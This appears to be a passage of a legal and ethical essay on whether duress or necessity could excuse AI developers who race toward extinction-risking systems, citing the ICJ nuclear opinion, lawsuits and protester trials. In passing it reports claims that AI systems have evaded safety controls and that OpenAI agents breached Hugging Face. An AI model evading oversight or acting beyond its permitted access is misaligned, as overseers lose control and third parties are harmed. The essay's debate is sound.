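Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, calls the racing plea the "Anthropic Defense", or "the counterfactual made me do it" (Elmore, in *Holly's basilisk*). She complains that it requires a company to be only slightly more responsible than its worst competitor. She would be right if courts accepted the plea without conditions, since the least careful developer would then set the standard for the rest. Her comparison with Nazi officers who claimed they were just following orders is less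 convincing, because those officers said the decision was not theirs, while Anthropic says its decision makes the world safer, which might be true.

Refusing the plea also creates a bad incentive, because a careful company in a country that enforces the rule might hold back while a careless one elsewhere carries on. Instead of refusing the plea, a court could deal with much of the problem by attaching conditions to it. The court could require the company to prove that the rival was close, much as the Law Commission once proposed that defendants should have to prove duress. It could also ask whether the company had told any government what it knew before acting on it.

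### Mercy

Hailsham accepted convicting coerced killers partly because officials could treat them leniently later. That leniency would be impossible after an extinction, because the developer and everyone who could pardon her would be dead.

If a system will kill either everyone or no one, a court can hear the developer's plea only if no one was killed. Jurors would see only people who had taken the risk and had apparently been right, and they might well become more lenient each time. This problem does not arise with ordinary risks such as drunk driving, because some drunk drivers hit people and the survivors give evidence.

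Courts would survive a smaller disaster. Elmore imagines a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to turn the public against AI but small enough to survive, and expects trials to follow. She knows developers would object that no law had forbidden what they did, and replies that defendants at Nuremberg said the same. Judge Cassese's worry about punishing people under rules that did not exist when they acted is a good reason for legislatures to define the offence now. One commenter on Elmore's essay would let company leaders escape punishment if they paused soon, but not if they waited for a catastrophe. It is unusual to offer mercy before the disaster, but the offer at least gives people a reason to stop.

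Civil law faces the same difficulty with timing. Lawfare gives the usual argument for civil liability, that the prospect of paying large damages encourages companies to be careful. But no company could pay for a catastrophe too large to insure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* therefore argues that courts should make developers pay for creating such a risk when a smaller, related accident reveals it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for catastrophic harm. A developer would have to pay even if she had taken every reasonable care, so competition would be no defence. By contrast, the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of ordinary negligence law, under which a developer is liable only if she acted unreasonably and can therefore argue about benefits and rivals.

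### A state's survival against humanity's

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, considered whether anyone may risk humanity's survival to save themselves, when the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered that the threat or use of these weapons would "generally" be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not reach a definite conclusion about extreme cases of self-defence in which a state's own survival is at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this answer, and the president, Judge Bedjaoui, carried it with his casting vote, according to the United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996).

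The judges had to vote on both parts of the answer together, and the seven who voted against it disagreed with one another, so the tie does not mean that half the court thought such a use lawful. Judges Weeramantry and Koroma thought every use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Judge Guillaume thought the law could not deny a state its last means of survival, and Judge Oda thought the court should have declined to give an opinion.

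Judge Shahabuddeen, in his *Dissenting Opinion* (1996), asked "which side should give way?" when a state's need to defend itself conflicts with the need to avoid imperilling the human species. He thought the court could and should have answered. Bedjaoui, despite his casting vote, thought it very rash to rank a state's survival above humanity's without hesitation. Weeramantry argued that no credible legal system could permit an act that might destroy the civilisation it belongs to, though the rules of a suicide club might. Even Vice-President Schwebel, who approved of some nuclear threats, could not accept a use that "would - or could" kill many millions of people and make much or all of the earth uninhabitable. The word "could" extends his objection to uses that only risk that outcome.

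A company racing to build AI has a much weaker claim than the state in the court's example. Losing the race would not destroy a country, and the UN Charter allows self-defence against an armed attack, but a rival's research is not an armed attack. A government might argue that an enemy with far more powerful AI would threaten its survival, and the judges did not settle that. But they were discussing weapons designed to kill, so their opinion can only be an analogy for people who hope that nobody will die.

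The judges also disagreed about what follows when the law neither permits nor prohibits an act. Guillaume concluded that states remain free to act as they think fit. Shahabuddeen held that, at least in a case of this kind, a state needs positive authority. AI developers currently have something like the freedom Guillaume described. Shahabuddeen's rule seems better suited to extinction risk, since everyone would suffer if the gap in the law turned out to be an oversight. Koroma complained that the majority had left states that might use nuclear weapons to judge whether they were acting lawfully, which is Coleridge's objection on a much larger scale.

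All fourteen judges agreed that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. The court based this duty on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and AI has no equivalent. Still, the same demand is reasonable for anyone who says they cannot safely stop alone. Elmore accuses AI companies of begging for regulation in public and lobbying against it in private. A company that did this could hardly plead that the race had left it no choice.

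### AI developers in court

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, asking the court to intervene before a catastrophe. In their complaint they object to the racing plea, arguing that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable" (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They rely on California's unfair competition law rather than alleging homicide, and say that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computer systems.

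In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to forbid the five companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than the best systems they had on the day of the lawsuit. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence that AI systems have evaded safety controls credible, but thinks the claims about extinction are speculative and the case for such a broad order is difficult to make. He points out that society allows aircraft and medicines although nobody can predict their behaviour with complete certainty. But regulators test both before the public may use them, so the comparison is a better argument for licensing AI than for leaving it unregulated.

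An advantage of an order against all five companies is that none of them could plead that the other four would carry on, though they could still point to developers abroad. A company that was the only one under an order could still make that plea. In September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to halt OpenAI's development of new models until it had better safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*). OpenAI could reasonably reply that its competitors would move ahead.

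A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants who developed or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". A legal nonprofit is relying on the law to sue OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The law applies to civil claims and does not mention competition, but it shows that a legislature can remove an excuse without waiting for judges to extend an old rule about murder.

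Criminal charges for endangering humanity would be harder to bring. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, an essay by a non-lawyer, considers reckless endangerment and public nuisance. The writer thinks American law tends to stop people from repeating roughly what has killed people before, rather than rely on speculation about what might. The essay's best comparison is with shoddy work on a safety-critical structure, such as building a bridge with poor materials. The writer thinks a prosecution or lawsuit could succeed if people generally accepted the facts about AI risk, which is a lot to assume.

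The law professor Matthew Tokson expects that a convincing prosecution over deadly misuse of AI would need internal documents showing that a company knew of the risk and did not take it seriously enough (Talk Android's *Could AI creators finally face criminal charges*). For extinction, prosecutors could easily show that developers knew of the risk, because several have published their estimates of it. It would be harder to prove that a company that spends heavily on safety did not take the risk seriously enough. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* argues for charging companies themselves, because a conviction puts shareholders' money and executives' careers at risk.

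So far, the people who have tried to use necessity are protesters. In February 2025 members of a group called Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's San Francisco offices and sat in front of it. The police told them they could continue a few feet away on the public pavement, but they refused to move (San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*). A comment on the online discussion *Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI* reports that the protesters planned to plead necessity. The jury was not persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, according to the Israeli news site ynet (*"First in the World"*, 2026). One of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, was sentenced to 14 days in jail, and said before going that the company bosses who knew the dangers and carried on were the ones behaving unconscionably (Al Bawaba's *First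 person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026)).

Kaufmyn and the developers both argue that they must do something otherwise wrong to prevent a catastrophe. Both also struggle to show that it would work and that they had no better option. Blocking one door for a few hours, for example, was never likely to stop the race. One jury's verdict does not bind any other court, but if fear of extinction cannot excuse a trespass, a company will find it hard to argue that the same fear excuses risking extinction.

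### The case for extending the bar

The best argument for applying the bar to extinction risk goes roughly like this:

1. Some decisions about innocent lives are not for a private person to make, however great the pressure.
2. Deciding to risk everyone's life is at least as serious as deciding to kill one person.
3. The people who would make this decision have a stake in it, and no court could correct them afterwards.
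4. If the law accepts the plea once, developers will use it repeatedly, and the risks will add up.
5. So neither duress nor necessity should be a defence for someone who knowingly creates an extinction risk.

The first premise is a fair statement of what Coleridge and Lord Mackay believed. It is less secure as a moral principle, because many legal systems excuse some people who kill under duress, and Lord Brandon voted for the English rule although he could not think it just.

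The second premise is plainly true of a 5% risk but plainly false of a small enough one. A one-in-eight-billion chance of killing everyone means one death on average, and most people would think it much less serious than a murder. The argument therefore needs a risk threshold, which is difficult to choose. The third premise is the best of the four, though a hearing before the launch would answer much of it.

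*On extinction risk over time and AI* defends something like the fourth. It argues that if accepting a risk of extinction is reasonable now, it will seem reasonable again later, and the repeated risks will make extinction nearly certain. It concludes that people have to draw the line now, because they can keep postponing a promise to draw it later. This is persuasive about people's tendency to postpone, but repeated risks don't have to add up to near certainty. If the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the size of the one before, the total never reaches 2%, but the danger remains because nobody is making the actual risks shrink.

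The conclusion also faces a legal difficulty, because a developer who could not plead necessity would make the same argument by saying that her risk was reasonable, and so not reckless. Only a law against the conduct itself, such as a ban on launching certain systems without permission, would exclude the argument.

### The case against

An opponent of extending the bar can argue as follows:

1. Nearly every useful activity puts lives at risk, so the law can forbid only unreasonable risks.
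2. Courts already allow duress and necessity for people who take risks without intending to kill.
3. The usual conditions of these defences are enough to defeat a developer who races for profit.
4. Some acts that risk extinction make it less likely overall, and a flat bar would forbid them too.
5. So the bar should stay where it is.

The first premise applies even to extinction, if the risk is small enough. Häggström notes that crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turning in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He would not object to an AI model with a one in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation. So a bar on every conceivable extinction risk would be absurd. But this does not justify a 5% risk, and ordinary activities such as driving do not threaten to kill everybody at once.

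The second is correct as a statement of English law, but the courts were considering frightened drivers who endangered a few people for a minute or two, so those cases are weak evidence of what judges would say about a danger to the whole world. They still put the burden on whoever wants to change the rule. In *Howe*, several judges thought that a controversial change to the defence should come from Parliament. By the same reasoning, judges should not extend the bar on their own.

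The third premise is mostly right, since a company racing for customers would fail several of the conditions. But the conditions work only if somebody applies them before the launch, and criminal courts normally apply them after the event. The online discussion *Is it a federal crime in the US to develop AGI* begins with a company that knows it may cause extinction and tells no outsider what it is doing. Strict conditions on a defence would not help stop that company unless another law made it disclose its plans.

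The last objection is the hardest to answer. Suppose engineers discover that a system already in operation has a 20% chance of killing everyone. They can stop it only with an untested shutdown procedure, which itself has a 1% chance of killing everyone. They have minutes to decide and nobody to ask. A flat bar on knowingly creating a risk of extinction would make them criminals for reducing the danger from 20% to 1%, so any acceptable rule has to allow the shutdown. A company that describes its own launch as this kind of rescue would need much better evidence than the engineers, because it is predicting what a rival will do rather than responding to a system that is already running.
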